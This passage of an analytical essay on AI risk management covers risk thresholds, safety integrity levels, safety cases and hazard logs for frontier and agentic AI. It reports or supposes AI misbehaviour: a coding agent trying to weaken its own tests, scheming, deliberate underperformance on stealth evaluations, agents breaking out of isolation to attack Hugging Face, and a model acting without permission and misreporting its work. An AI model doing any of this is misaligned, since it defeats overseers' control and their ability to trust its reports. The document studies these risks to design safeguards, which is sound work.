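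The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble the demands the guard will face in use. Red-team prompts meet neither condition. Testers who find a promising attack try variations on it, so 15,000 prompts based on 50 ideas may provide little more evidence than 50 trials. Fifty trials without a failure would show only that the failure probability is below 6%. Testers also choose prompts they expect to cause failures, so the guard might fail far more often in testing than on the ward. It might also fail less often in testing, if the ward produces a case that no tester imagined.

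Deliberate attacks cause a further problem, because someone who gets past a safeguard once can use the same method again. Bengio and colleagues report a 50% success rate for attackers given ten tries. If the tries were independent, each would have about a 7% chance of success, and a developer could describe the safeguard as SIL 1. But the failure probability per attacker is 50%, which is too high for any level in the table.

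The table is also meant for safeguards that rarely have to act. A filter on a public chatbot may have to stop thousands of dangerous requests a day. At 5,000 a day, a filter that fails 0.02% of the time lets one through every day. For safeguards in constant use, engineers instead set a maximum failure rate per hour. One failure in 5,000 years is one in about 44 million hours, during which the filter would receive about 9 billion dangerous requests. Developers could not run enough trials to demonstrate such a rate. They would have to argue, with separate evidence, that most failures do no harm, for instance because the answer is useless without a laboratory.

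### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The hospital's limit of one death in 5,000 years was invented for the example. A real hospital would need a limit from someone with the authority to set it.

Khlaaf and Myers West base their view of who should decide how much risk is acceptable on the work of Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. They distinguish *risk tolerance*, the amount of risk that a society or person will put up with, from a *risk threshold*, the level above which someone has to act. Engineers can estimate a risk, but how much of it people will accept depends on those people's values. Starr therefore held that in a democracy a technologist's role ends with the estimate. He saw it as a sign of an autocratic society when experts also make the decision.

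For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of one death a year for every 10,000 people, about the same as the ordinary risks of daily life. His design target was one death a year for every 100 million people, about a hundredth of the minimum risk everyone faces from natural hazards.

Even when a risk is below the upper limit, British regulators expect its owner to keep reducing it until it is *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). Feakins and colleagues explain that the owner may stop when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For example, the pharmacy might currently expect one death in 500 years. Dose limits that cost £5,000 and last ten years would reduce this to one in 5,000 years. They would cost about £280,000 per death prevented, so the pharmacy should buy them. Hiring a night pharmacist for £60,000 a year would then reduce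 the risk to one death in 50,000 years, but this would cost more than £300 million per death prevented, so the pharmacy could reasonably refuse. A particular person has to accept the remaining risk, which is called the *residual risk*.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that no society has yet held the necessary debate about AI, and that AI companies have taken over deciding how much risk other people should bear, "including number of deaths". Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as the standard for defence systems, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. Rejecting that comparison altogether would go too far in a hospital, where patients would suffer if the pharmacy turned down an AI assistant that made a tenth as many errors as its pharmacists. Still, human performance can't be the only standard, because one flaw in a widely used assistant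 could lead a thousand pharmacists to give the same wrong dose on the same day, which one pharmacist's mistake wouldn't do.

The charge that companies have taken over the decision is largely fair. But Starr came from the nuclear industry, so Khlaaf and Myers West can hardly object to technologists proposing a threshold. Their objection must be that nobody outside the AI companies can reject what the companies propose.

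### Thresholds for frontier AI

Developers can reply that they have to decide now whether to release a model, and that a risk threshold doesn't help if nobody can tell whether a model meets it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose a compromise in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably than *capability thresholds*, which specify abilities that would make a model too dangerous. They recommend that companies define a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They agree with Khlaaf and Myers West that companies are not best placed to choose, and call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds.

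A company might decide that its model should add no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a mass-casualty attack. If 50 people a year seriously attempt one, the model can raise each person's chance of success by no more than two in a million on average. No test could detect such a small change. The company would instead ask experts which ability would make a much larger difference, such as solving the step at which most attempts fail, and test whether the model has it. Outsiders who see only this capability threshold can't check the experts' guesses, so the company should publish those as well.

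Developers often leave out the risk threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance. The assessors treat each of the developer's capability thresholds as an implicit tolerance, but find the wording vague. For example, one threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" without defining "severe". The assessors ask for a maximum acceptable risk in each domain, ideally with a probability and a severity.

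Governments have begun to set limits too. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace these efforts to the AI summit in Seoul, where 16 developers signed safety commitments. They find that most thresholds since then have been qualitative, such as "meaningful uplift" for someone making a biological weapon. California's SB 53 more concretely defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The European Union's code of practice requires developers to model and estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but doesn't define them.

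California's law weakens the claim that companies alone decide how much risk is acceptable, because elected legislators chose how much harm counts as a catastrophe. But as Jackson and colleagues describe it, the law gives a figure only for severity. A company still has to decide what probability of an event with 50 deaths to accept.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, place the choice of criteria for acceptable risk in the planning stage, before anyone looks for risks. A company that sees its test results first can choose a threshold that its model already passes.

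### Whether capability levels work like safety integrity levels

The critics disagree about the levels that AI companies already use. Feakins and colleagues see a "potential analogue" of SILs in Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels, which tie a model's dangerous abilities to the safeguards it needs. They would like industry standards to support these levels, as a standard does for the car industry's version of SILs, although they note long-standing reservations about SILs. Khlaaf and Myers West see only unquantified claims in the frameworks, where the companies promise to avoid "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or giving a number.

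Capability levels resemble SILs in that a more dangerous system needs stronger safeguards. But a SIL specifies how often a safeguard may fail, while a capability level mostly describes how dangerous the model would be without one. In the pharmacy example, a capability level would establish that the assistant can state a fatal dose and must have a guard, but not how many fatal doses the guard may miss.

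Feakins and colleagues give an example of what such a figure could add. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that a training method had reduced scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, from over 10% to under 1%. This is a risk reduction factor of at least 10, the minimum for SIL 1. The comparison is generous, because it assumes that the tests were representative and that the model didn't recognise them as tests. Even so, it shows that what counts as a large improvement in AI research may be small by the standards of a chemical plant.

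### Catastrophic risks

The worst severity category in Khlaaf's matrix starts at a single death, so a missed melanoma that kills one patient could get the same severity rating as the end of civilisation.

Multiplying probability by severity creates a different problem. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear infinite, as it does in Hendrycks and Mazeika's formula. They suggest that ALARP eases the difficulty, but it is hard to see how. Under ALARP, a developer weighs the cost of a precaution against the harm it prevents. No cost is disproportionate to infinite harm, so a developer who applied ALARP literally could never release anything.

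A limit on probability avoids the infinity, but it has to cover more than *individual risk*, the chance that a given person dies. Starr's upper figure, one death per 10,000 people a year, concerns only individual risk. Taken alone, it would permit a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that everybody dies at once. The expected toll would be about 800,000 deaths a year, and the chance of extinction within a century would be about 1%. Regulators therefore also need a limit on *societal risk*, the probability of an event with many deaths. Khlaaf and Myers West associate an emphasis on societal risk with autocratic governments and armed forces, but they also report Starr's observation that democracies use both scales.

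Bloomfield and Rushby hold that existential threats require "massive assurance" even if they are improbable, and complain that regulators concentrate on "trivial tests". The 3/*n* rule supports their argument. To show by testing that the chance of disaster in each use is below one in a million, developers would need 3 million trials without a disaster, and they couldn't safely make the trials realistic. So they would need several barriers that fail independently. Three barriers that each fail once in 100 times would together fail once in a million, but only if a model that can get past one barrier is no more likely to get past the others.

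After setting this standard, Bloomfield and Rushby put existential threats aside as remote, because in October 2025 they considered human-level AI a long way off. They gave no number or method for this estimate of likelihood, and assurance specialists normally send such estimates back. They thought the urgent concern was harm from systems slightly more powerful than those of 2025, "acting together with humans".

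Less than a year later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without a human directing them. The attack was not an existential threat, and it supports the warning about slightly more powerful systems. But an analyst who rated loss of control as improbable in 2025 because Bloomfield and Rushby thought it remote should reconsider that rating.

### Risk models with numbers

Nuclear engineers also lacked data about catastrophes. In 1975, the Reactor Safety Study broke a reactor accident down into smaller events, assigned a probability to each and combined the probabilities. Jackson and colleagues explain that this method, *probabilistic risk assessment*, assumes that engineers can identify most ways of failing in advance. That assumption fits general-purpose AI poorly. The method in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) still traces each path from hazard to harm, but according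 to Jackson and colleagues, it produces bands of risk with documented assumptions, not single probabilities. These results are closer to a carefully explained risk matrix than to those of a reactor study.

Others have tried to produce figures. Murray, Quarks and colleagues modelled nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a project led by the non-profit SaferAI. For each, they multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. They did this first for attackers without AI, then for attackers whose AI could solve hacking tasks of a given difficulty.

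In an invented example, 100 gangs that each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $200,000 of damage per success would cause $20 million of damage a year. If AI raises these figures to 120 gangs, 25 attempts, 6% and $220,000, the total nearly doubles to $39.6 million. Errors also multiply, so if each of the four estimates is twice its true value, the estimated total is 16 times the true figure.

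Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts whom Murray and colleagues approached made the estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. Each expert had to supply about 50 estimates with ranges, discuss them with the others and then revise them. Because this takes weeks or months, a language model simulating five experts estimated the effect of AI in the other scenarios, and one human expert checked its figures for implausible values.

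In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in late 2025 increased the expected damage. In the other two the damage fell, but this may not be a real decrease, because it came partly from the language model giving narrower ranges than those in the baseline. When the language model estimated the same ransomware scenario as the human experts, its probabilities were within 15% of theirs, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The resulting increases in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten, and each safety integrity level (SIL) spans a factor of ten. Whether a developer needs a safeguard at SIL 2 or SIL 3 could therefore depend on whether the estimates come from human experts or a language model.

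The human experts' estimates are not a reliable benchmark either. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline the estimate was supposed to start from, and another gave the same answer however difficult the hacking task was. Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions, but published them so that experts could see where they disagree. This is a good reason, because a critic can challenge a 6% success rate more easily than a claim of "meaningful uplift".

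Jackson and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the SaferAI models, warn that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent. But an AI system that writes better phishing emails, for instance, probably also writes better malicious code. A model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that could be related in this way, and ignoring such links can make the worst outcomes look rarer than they are. The SaferAI models also cover only deliberate misuse, so a payroll company couldn't use them to estimate how often its coding agent will pay people twice.

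### Deciding with a poor estimate

A rough estimate of risk is often enough to make a decision. Suppose the payroll company expects wrong payments somewhere between once a year and once in 20 years, and its customers will accept them once in 100 years. Even once in 20 years is too often, so the company needs another safeguard and would waste money on a more precise estimate. If the range were once in 50 to once in 2,000 years, the company would have to narrow the estimate, add the safeguard anyway or hold back the release.

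The company could record its decisions like this, again with invented entries:

| Hazard | Limit, and who set it | Estimate, and where it came from | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-1: The system sends payments that differ from customers' orders | Once in 100 years; customers, in their contracts | Once in 1 to 20 years; records of past releases | Compare all payments with the orders before sending them |
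| H-3: People without permission can read bank details | Once in 500 years; the company's board, after consulting customers | Unknown for a determined attacker; the red team had only ten days | Require a second person to approve risky changes; the chief executive accepts the residual risk for six months |
| H-4: The system uses other organisations' computers without permission | No level accepted; the company's board | None; nobody has tested for it | Cut the agent off from outside networks |

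The payroll company has no estimate for H-4 and doesn't need one, because it can remove the agent's means of causing the hazard. A developer whose agents have to use the internet can't do this, and needs an estimate that nobody yet knows how to make. The figures for H-1 come from one version of the model, so when its supplier releases a new version, the payroll company should change that estimate to "unknown" until it has new evidence.

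## Writing a safety case

The payroll company now has a list of hazards, some test results and a limit for each risk. It still has to explain why these justify letting its coding agent release changes to customers. It can do this in a safety case, a specific argument that the chief executive or an outside reviewer can accept or reject.

### From design rules to arguments

The British nuclear industry introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries later adopted them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) attributes this spread to criticism of the earlier approach in energy, petrochemicals and transport, where assurance meant following specific rules about how to design a product. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not encourage companies to assess the safety of their systems thoroughly. With a safety case,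 the company itself must argue that its system is safe, and reviewers assume that it is unsafe until the argument convinces them.

The UK Ministry of Defence's 2007 definition, which Feakins and colleagues quote, requires a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". An argument fails this definition if only its author can follow it or if its logic has a gap.

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective has to be an outcome, such as "customers' employees receive the right pay," rather than a description of what the company did, such as "we tested the agent with the best available methods."

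Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, use a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence, to which they add defeaters:

- A *claim* is a statement, usually about the system, that could turn out to be false.
- *Evidence* is information such as test results, logs or expert opinion.
- An *argument* explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, supports a claim.
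- A *defeater* is a stated reason why a claim might be false or why the evidence might not support it.

The other common notation, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), calls claims "goals" and evidence "solutions". According to Feakins and colleagues, three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a GSN-based safety case by 2014.

### A fragment for the coding agent

One of the payroll company's requirements is that the agent must not be able to change the tests that protect payments. In the red team's trial, the agent tried to weaken a protected test in 14 of 200 tasks, and the block held every time. The company could use this result in its safety case as follows:

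| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim C-1 | In the current release pipeline, the agent cannot weaken the tests that protect payments |
| Evidence E-1 | The block stopped all 14 attempts in the trial |
| Argument A-1 | The block is a permission setting on the server. It refuses every change from the agent's account, whatever method the agent uses. C-1 therefore holds if the setting works (E-1), is switched on in the live pipeline (C-2) and covers every file that the tests depend on (C-3) |
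| Claim C-2, with evidence E-2 | The setting is switched on; a program checks it before each release |
| Claim C-3, with evidence E-3 | The setting covers every file; the engineer has made a list of them |
| Defeater D-1 | The tests depend on the simulated bank, which the agent can edit |
| Defeater D-2 | The engineer may lift the protection if the agent asks her to |

E-1 is weak evidence without A-1. Even if the 14 attempts were independent, the result would be compatible with a block that fails nearly one time in five. With A-1, the trial only has to confirm that an ordinary permission setting works as it normally does. C-1 then depends mostly on C-2 and C-3, which someone who looked only at the trial might not have thought to check.

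D-1 shows that C-3 is false, because the agent could leave every test alone and edit the simulated bank so that a faulty change passes. The company can protect the simulated bank too, repeat the trial and record D-1 as resolved. It can resolve D-2 with a rule that only someone outside the release team may lift the protection. If the company can't resolve a defeater, it has to estimate the remaining risk and find someone with the authority to accept it.

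C-1 is a small part of the full case. The company's customers will accept wrong payments at most once in 100 years, and the argument has to use claims like C-1 to show that wrong payments will be no more frequent than that.

### The frontier AI versions

In 2024, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, proposed four kinds of argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe:

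- **Inability:** the system could not cause one even if nobody tried to stop it.
- **Control:** the measures around the system are strong enough to prevent one.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause one but will not.
- **Deference:** credible AI advisers judge that the system is safe. This is meant for systems much more powerful than those of 2024.

The payroll fragment is a control argument, because the agent did try to weaken the tests. Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers mostly relied on inability arguments, which are the simplest kind but stop working as models improve.

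Their own template, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute), is an inability argument about cyberattacks. It starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, then splits this into claims about conventional and novel attacks. For conventional attacks, the developer lists *risk models*, each combining an attacker, a type of attack and a target. In one, a data analyst with no security training looks for weaknesses in a power grid or a hospital network. The developer has to show that the model would not make the analyst as effective as a security professional with one to three years' experience.

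Nobody can safely test a model's attacks on a real power grid, so the developer gives the model practice puzzles in which it has to break into a computer and find a hidden string of characters. Goemans and colleagues call this *substitution*, because it replaces a claim about real attacks with a claim about puzzles. The test score is evidence only for the claim about puzzles, so the developer also needs to argue that the puzzles resemble real attacks. The template includes this as a separate claim with its own evidence. One defeater for this claim is that evaluators may choose puzzles that the model is bad at, because their company wants to release it.

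The template also shows that a carefully structured argument can easily contain a gap. Goemans and colleagues say the claim that every attack is either conventional or novel is "logically true" and needs no evidence. But they define conventional attacks as those that use well-understood, currently observed techniques, and novel attacks as those that use currently unknown methods. An attack that researchers have described but nobody has carried out fits neither definition. The template could close this gap by defining "novel" as everything that isn't conventional, but then the novel category would include attacks the developer could have tested for.

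A developer using the template today would also have to extend it to cover attacks by autonomous AI, because it only covers AI that helps human attackers. In 2024 its authors still considered autonomous attacks speculative, but OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face.

Hilton and colleagues at the UK institute followed in 2025 with *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety*. According to Feakins and colleagues, the paper listed open problems as basic as which notation to use and what the top claim should be.

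### Whether Google DeepMind confused a target with an argument

Khlaaf and Myers West object to how Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses the term "safety case". They quote its definition of a "safety case with red-team validation" as "a robustness target set based on a safety case". They say that in engineering, people first decide through risk analysis and public debate how much risk to accept, and the safety case then shows whether a system meets that limit, rather than setting it. A developer that derives the limit from its own safety case could end up with a limit that the case already satisfies.

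The objection is right if "target" means the amount of harm that people will accept. But the word "robustness" suggests that it means how well a safeguard has to work, and engineers routinely derive that kind of target. The hospital pharmacy did so when it used its limit of one death in 5,000 years to work out how often its guard could fail. Khlaaf and Myers West treat hazard analysis as part of a safety case, and one purpose of hazard analysis is to produce requirements for safeguards. Their better complaint is that the framework sets no limit on harm, like the pharmacy's, from which to derive a target for the safeguards.

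They also complain that the framework lists a safety case as a mitigation. They are right that a safety case is an argument and doesn't block a dangerous answer, and a developer that counted it among its safeguards would be using the argument as evidence for itself. But a rule against releasing a model until reviewers accept its safety case can reduce risk. The rule restrains the company's managers rather than the model, and it works only if the reviewers are free to refuse.

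Their quotation comes from the page on which DeepMind introduced the framework in 2024. Version 3.0 followed in September 2025. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) report that under this version DeepMind releases a model externally only after judging the results of its capability assessment acceptable. They read version 3.0 together with a safety case that DeepMind had published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and still could not tell whether that case had informed the model's release or was a research exercise.

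### Three objections from York

Feakins and colleagues criticise the cyber template because one of its claims, that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, rests on evidence with no argument in between. This is true of the diagram, where three pieces of evidence support the claim: the developer monitors for new kinds of attack, will revise the safety case if it finds one, and can quickly take the model offline. The accompanying text does give a reason for this approach, which is that developers can't test for attacks nobody has thought of and so have to watch for them after release.

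More seriously, this reasoning supports a different claim. A fire alarm and a sprinkler don't show that a building can't catch fire. At best, the evidence could show that the developer will stop novel attacks before they do unacceptable harm. The template lists two defeaters for even that claim: the harm could come faster than the response, and developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. Goemans and colleagues don't answer either one, leaving both for a fuller case.

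Another objection concerns *risk cases*, which roughly set out a system's dangers instead of the reasons for thinking it safe. Clymer and colleagues suggested reviewing them alongside safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. But they add that the original proposal was to replace safety cases with risk cases, and rejecting that does not rule out using both. Assurance specialists recommend something similar. Barrett and colleagues wrote three *counter-cases*, structured arguments against parts of DeepMind's safety case, taking the idea from guidance that Bloomfield co-wrote in 2020.

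Feakins and colleagues also report that Clymer and colleagues want to turn safety-case arguments into "hard standards". Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases belong to a kind of regulation that sets goals and leaves companies to work out how to meet them. The history supports this objection. Safety cases spread because fixed rules had failed to make companies think about their own systems. Setting fixed rules for frontier models now would be risky, because an argument that holds for one model may fail for the next.

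Still, some arguments should become rules. If every company with a coding agent has to argue that the agent can't edit its own tests, a regulator could require that restriction and leave reviewers more time for harder questions. Feakins and colleagues want industry standards for frontier AI too, so the disagreement is mostly about which parts of an argument are settled enough to standardise.

### Whether "it was only a sketch" is a good reply

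One possible reply is that the frontier papers were never presented as finished work. Buhl and colleagues write that their example only illustrates what a safety case might look like, and that they do not claim it would be sound. Goemans and colleagues call their template a proof of concept and warn that some of its claims could be false.

The cyber template was written with knowledge of safety engineers' work and builds on it. It draws on templates for autonomous vehicles that Bloomfield, Khlaaf and others published in 2021, and it acknowledges Bloomfield's comments. It also suggests using STPA or FMEA to support the claim that a developer has found all the major risks.

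This reply is a better defense of research papers than of companies. A researcher can publish an incomplete argument for others to improve, but a company that relies on that argument to release a model needs it to be complete.

### Paper safety

Engineers had doubts about safety cases long before AI companies adopted them. In 2009 Charles Haddon-Cave published a review of the wider issues surrounding the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. Feakins and colleagues cite this review for the idea of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone had already decided.

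Leveson and other critics warn that safety cases can give false assurance. Confirmation bias is part of the danger, because people whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Buhl and colleagues say there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

Within AI safety, Ryan Greenblatt made a similar complaint in a 2025 blog post, *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They answer that developers writing a proper safety case do collect evidence about risk throughout development. Their answer describes how engineers should write a safety case, but Greenblatt is worried about what happens when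 a company wants to release its model. A team writing a safety case has failed at its task if it concludes that the risk is high, whereas a team writing a risk report can reach that conclusion.

Khlaaf and Myers West consider confirmation bias a solved problem because authors can write defeaters into their own safety cases. DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is a useful test of this claim because it includes defeaters that DeepMind itself identified.

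### What reviewers found in DeepMind's case

Barrett and colleagues reviewed that case using *Assurance 2.0*, a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby. It requires "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Reviewers search every step for defeaters, or reasons to doubt it, and the authors must resolve each one or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. Barrett and colleagues followed Leveson's advice and tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

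DeepMind's top claim was that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned. The argument had two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both the stealth of a top human expert and *situational awareness*, an understanding of its own circumstances.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

The logic is valid, because a model that needs both abilities to cause harm is harmless if it lacks either one. DeepMind tested the second premise with evaluations, but they don't support the conclusion if the first premise is false. DeepMind labelled part of its support for the first premise "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found no threat modelling or examples there, only a short comparison with human employees, based on the claim that ordinary oversight has kept all but the exceptionally skilled from sabotaging their company.

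The reviewers offered two counterexamples, neither of which required stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

The Knight Capital example does not meet the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, which requires at least $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The CrowdStrike outage probably does, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Both were accidents, and DeepMind was concerned with deliberate harm, but a misaligned model with access to a similar update system would only need to get one bad change past review. That may take far less stealth than a top human expert has.

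The reviewers had to supply a definition because DeepMind's case had none. In a related paper, DeepMind wrote that society should decide which harms count as severe. Its critics Khlaaf and Myers West similarly want society to decide how much risk is acceptable. But a developer can leave the final decision to society and still state how much harm its safety case covers, and nobody can check the case without that information.

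DeepMind listed defeaters to its own case, but that did not solve the problem of bias. It expected the case to hold in the near future despite them, without estimating the remaining risks or explaining why they were acceptable. In the payroll example, this would be like noting that the agent can edit the simulated bank and then releasing the software. Defeaters help only if someone has to answer them, and an author may miss the most damaging ones.

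It is less clear how much Assurance 2.0 itself contributed. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the project for three months. They report that many of their later findings were already evident when they first read the case without a set procedure, although they had studied the method the week before. The structured review did not include a few significant points from that first reading. Bloomfield also co-wrote the review of DeepMind's case, so it isn't an independent trial of his method. The review is better evidence that outsiders with experience of safety cases can find serious gaps than that they need Assurance 2.0 to find them.

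### How confident a reader should be

Goemans and colleagues suggest giving each claim in the cyber template a probability instead of treating it as either true or false. This would show how quickly small doubts accumulate. If a conclusion depends on ten independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%.

Finding probabilities that deserve any trust is much harder. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Mylius and others, 2025) addresses this problem. In the 2026 review, two team members considered how much more likely each piece of evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. For example, a model that lacks stealth will probably fail a test of stealth. But a model capable of stealth may fail on purpose, which would conceal its ability, so failure is weak evidence that a model lacks stealth unless the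 developer can rule out deliberate underperformance.

Barrett and colleagues published the results of this exercise in words rather than numbers, because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. They judged that DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did not robustly show top human-level stealth on those tasks, and only weak support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in actual use. The two reviewers found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but they did not find the results directly useful.

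### The York example under the same tests

Feakins and colleagues give their own worked example in GSN. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". Two hazardous events come below this, deceptive alignment and the ability to help people build weapons, with goals below them for controlling each event at different stages of the system's life.

The goals at the bottom rest directly on evidence. GSN permits this, but Feakins and colleagues criticised the cyber template for it. Much of the evidence comes from published research on techniques such as filtering training data. A paper showing that filtering worked on one model is not evidence that it worked on another. To use the paper, a developer would need to argue that the two models are similar in the relevant ways, or test its own model.

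A larger problem is that Feakins and colleagues don't specify a number of deaths, an amount of damage or a probability in the wording of the top goal or in their written explanation of the example, although they attach defined terms to the goal. They had asked who decides when a misspecified goal is serious enough to count as a hazardous event, and a reader could ask them who decides when an impact is catastrophic. The goal also excludes smaller harms, although they had pointed out that misalignment can cause many of them.

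They could reply that the example is only an illustration, which is true, but the authors they criticise said the same about theirs.

A numerical risk limit would tell a reviewer exactly what the developer had promised, but showing that a system meets it would not be easy. In their safety case sketch, Buhl and colleagues treat a risk as unacceptable if the system has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. To show by observation alone, with 95% confidence, that the risk is below this limit, the developer would need about 30 million years of operation without such an event. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative limit because they thought a number would suggest a precision that nobody could deliver.

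A developer can still improve on the goal of "no catastrophic impact" by specifying how much harm the goal covers, naming whoever set that limit, and stating which parts of the argument rest on judgement. If the developer can't connect its test results to a probability, the safety case should list that as an unresolved defeater, and whoever approves the release should have to sign beneath it.

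## Keeping the analysis current from training to retirement

The payroll company's safety case describes its coding agent on the day the chief executive approves it. A month later the supplier has released a new model, the engineer has let the agent read customers' help requests, and the company has its first customers in a country where banks settle payments differently. Any of these changes could make part of the argument false, and nobody would learn this by rereading the document.

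Engineers therefore keep working on a safety case for as long as the system exists. Feakins and colleagues describe it as a *through-life* document, maintained from development to decommissioning, when the owner takes the system out of service. They cite the established term "shelf-ware" for cases that nobody maintains. Starting early also makes some hazards easier to remove. Before building the agent, the payroll company could have decided never to let it touch the code that sends payments. That decision would be much harder once the engineers relied on the agent for that code.

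### The hazard log

A *hazard log* is a running record of each hazard, its controls and the person responsible for it. The payroll company's log might contain this invented entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | H-4: The system uses other organisations' computers without permission |
| Risk owner | The head of operations, who can switch the agent off |
| Safety requirement | The agent must have no connection to outside networks |
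| Evidence | A test of the network block on 3 March, with version 5 of the model |
| Status | Controlled; the risk owner accepts the residual risk until 1 September |
| Reopen if | The model changes; the agent gets a new tool; the agent tries to connect to an outside network, even if the block holds; another company has a similar accident |

The risk owner needs the power to act. Naming a junior engineer who couldn't stop a release would only give the company someone to blame. Harbottle recalls in *Building safety and risk* that lines of accountability in British military aviation were confusing before the inquiry into the loss of the Nimrod aircraft. A similar reform followed the Grenfell Tower fire in London, and now requires "accountable persons" to produce safety cases for tall residential buildings.

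The last row of the log entry lists the triggers for reopening the analysis. In their sketch of a frontier safety case, Buhl and colleagues allow for a year of expected improvements in prompts and supporting software, plus some further training, and require a new case once the model exceeds that margin. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed to consider updating the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and to revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities. A calendar or a capability test won't detect a change in people's behaviour, such as an approver who has stopped reading what she approves, so the risk owner has to check for that separately.

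### Whether frontier safety cases start too late

Feakins and colleagues object that in frontier safety cases, developers mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because they tested it and found nothing wrong. They compare this with aircraft, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, not because test planes didn't crash. Aircraft makers do run tests, such as for bird strikes on propellers, but these are one step among many. For a language model, the earlier decisions might include changing the training data to limit its knowledge of biological weapons. Managers might also reject a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

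The papers that Feakins and colleagues criticise do mention earlier stages. Clymer and colleagues deliberately concentrate on deployment decisions, but add that developers could adapt their framework to decide whether to continue training. Buhl and colleagues use deployment as their main example and suggest that a safety case could also inform the decision to start a training run. Hilton and colleagues discuss steps during development, including a separate "pretraining safety case", and ask how far current training encourages deception. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge all of this, so their objection is about how much emphasis the earlier stages get, and it is fair.

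AI companies' own policies also covered more than release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that early policies typically scheduled evaluations during training and after deployment, and set conditions for halting development. But these were still mainly tests, so they did not answer the engineers' objection, which is about how systems are designed.

The aircraft comparison also has a weakness, because engineers can usually predict how a change to an engine will affect it, while AI developers often have to train a model to find out what a change does. Developers therefore depend more on tests, which sometimes do catch problems. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an interview in which the company's head of safety systems explained that the model was less honest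 than its predecessor about what it had done, and would continue with a task without asking permission.

### The 2026 breaches

METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that Anthropic said, after OpenAI's disclosure, that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. Anthropic had misconfigured those evaluations, the earliest of which took place in April.

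In both cases the harm came from testing rather than customer use, so even a perfect argument that the models were safe to release would not have covered it. The companies' frameworks had a similar gap. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, but required them during development only at the higher "Critical" level. The risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) applied to models released outside the company, but to internal ones only in some cases.

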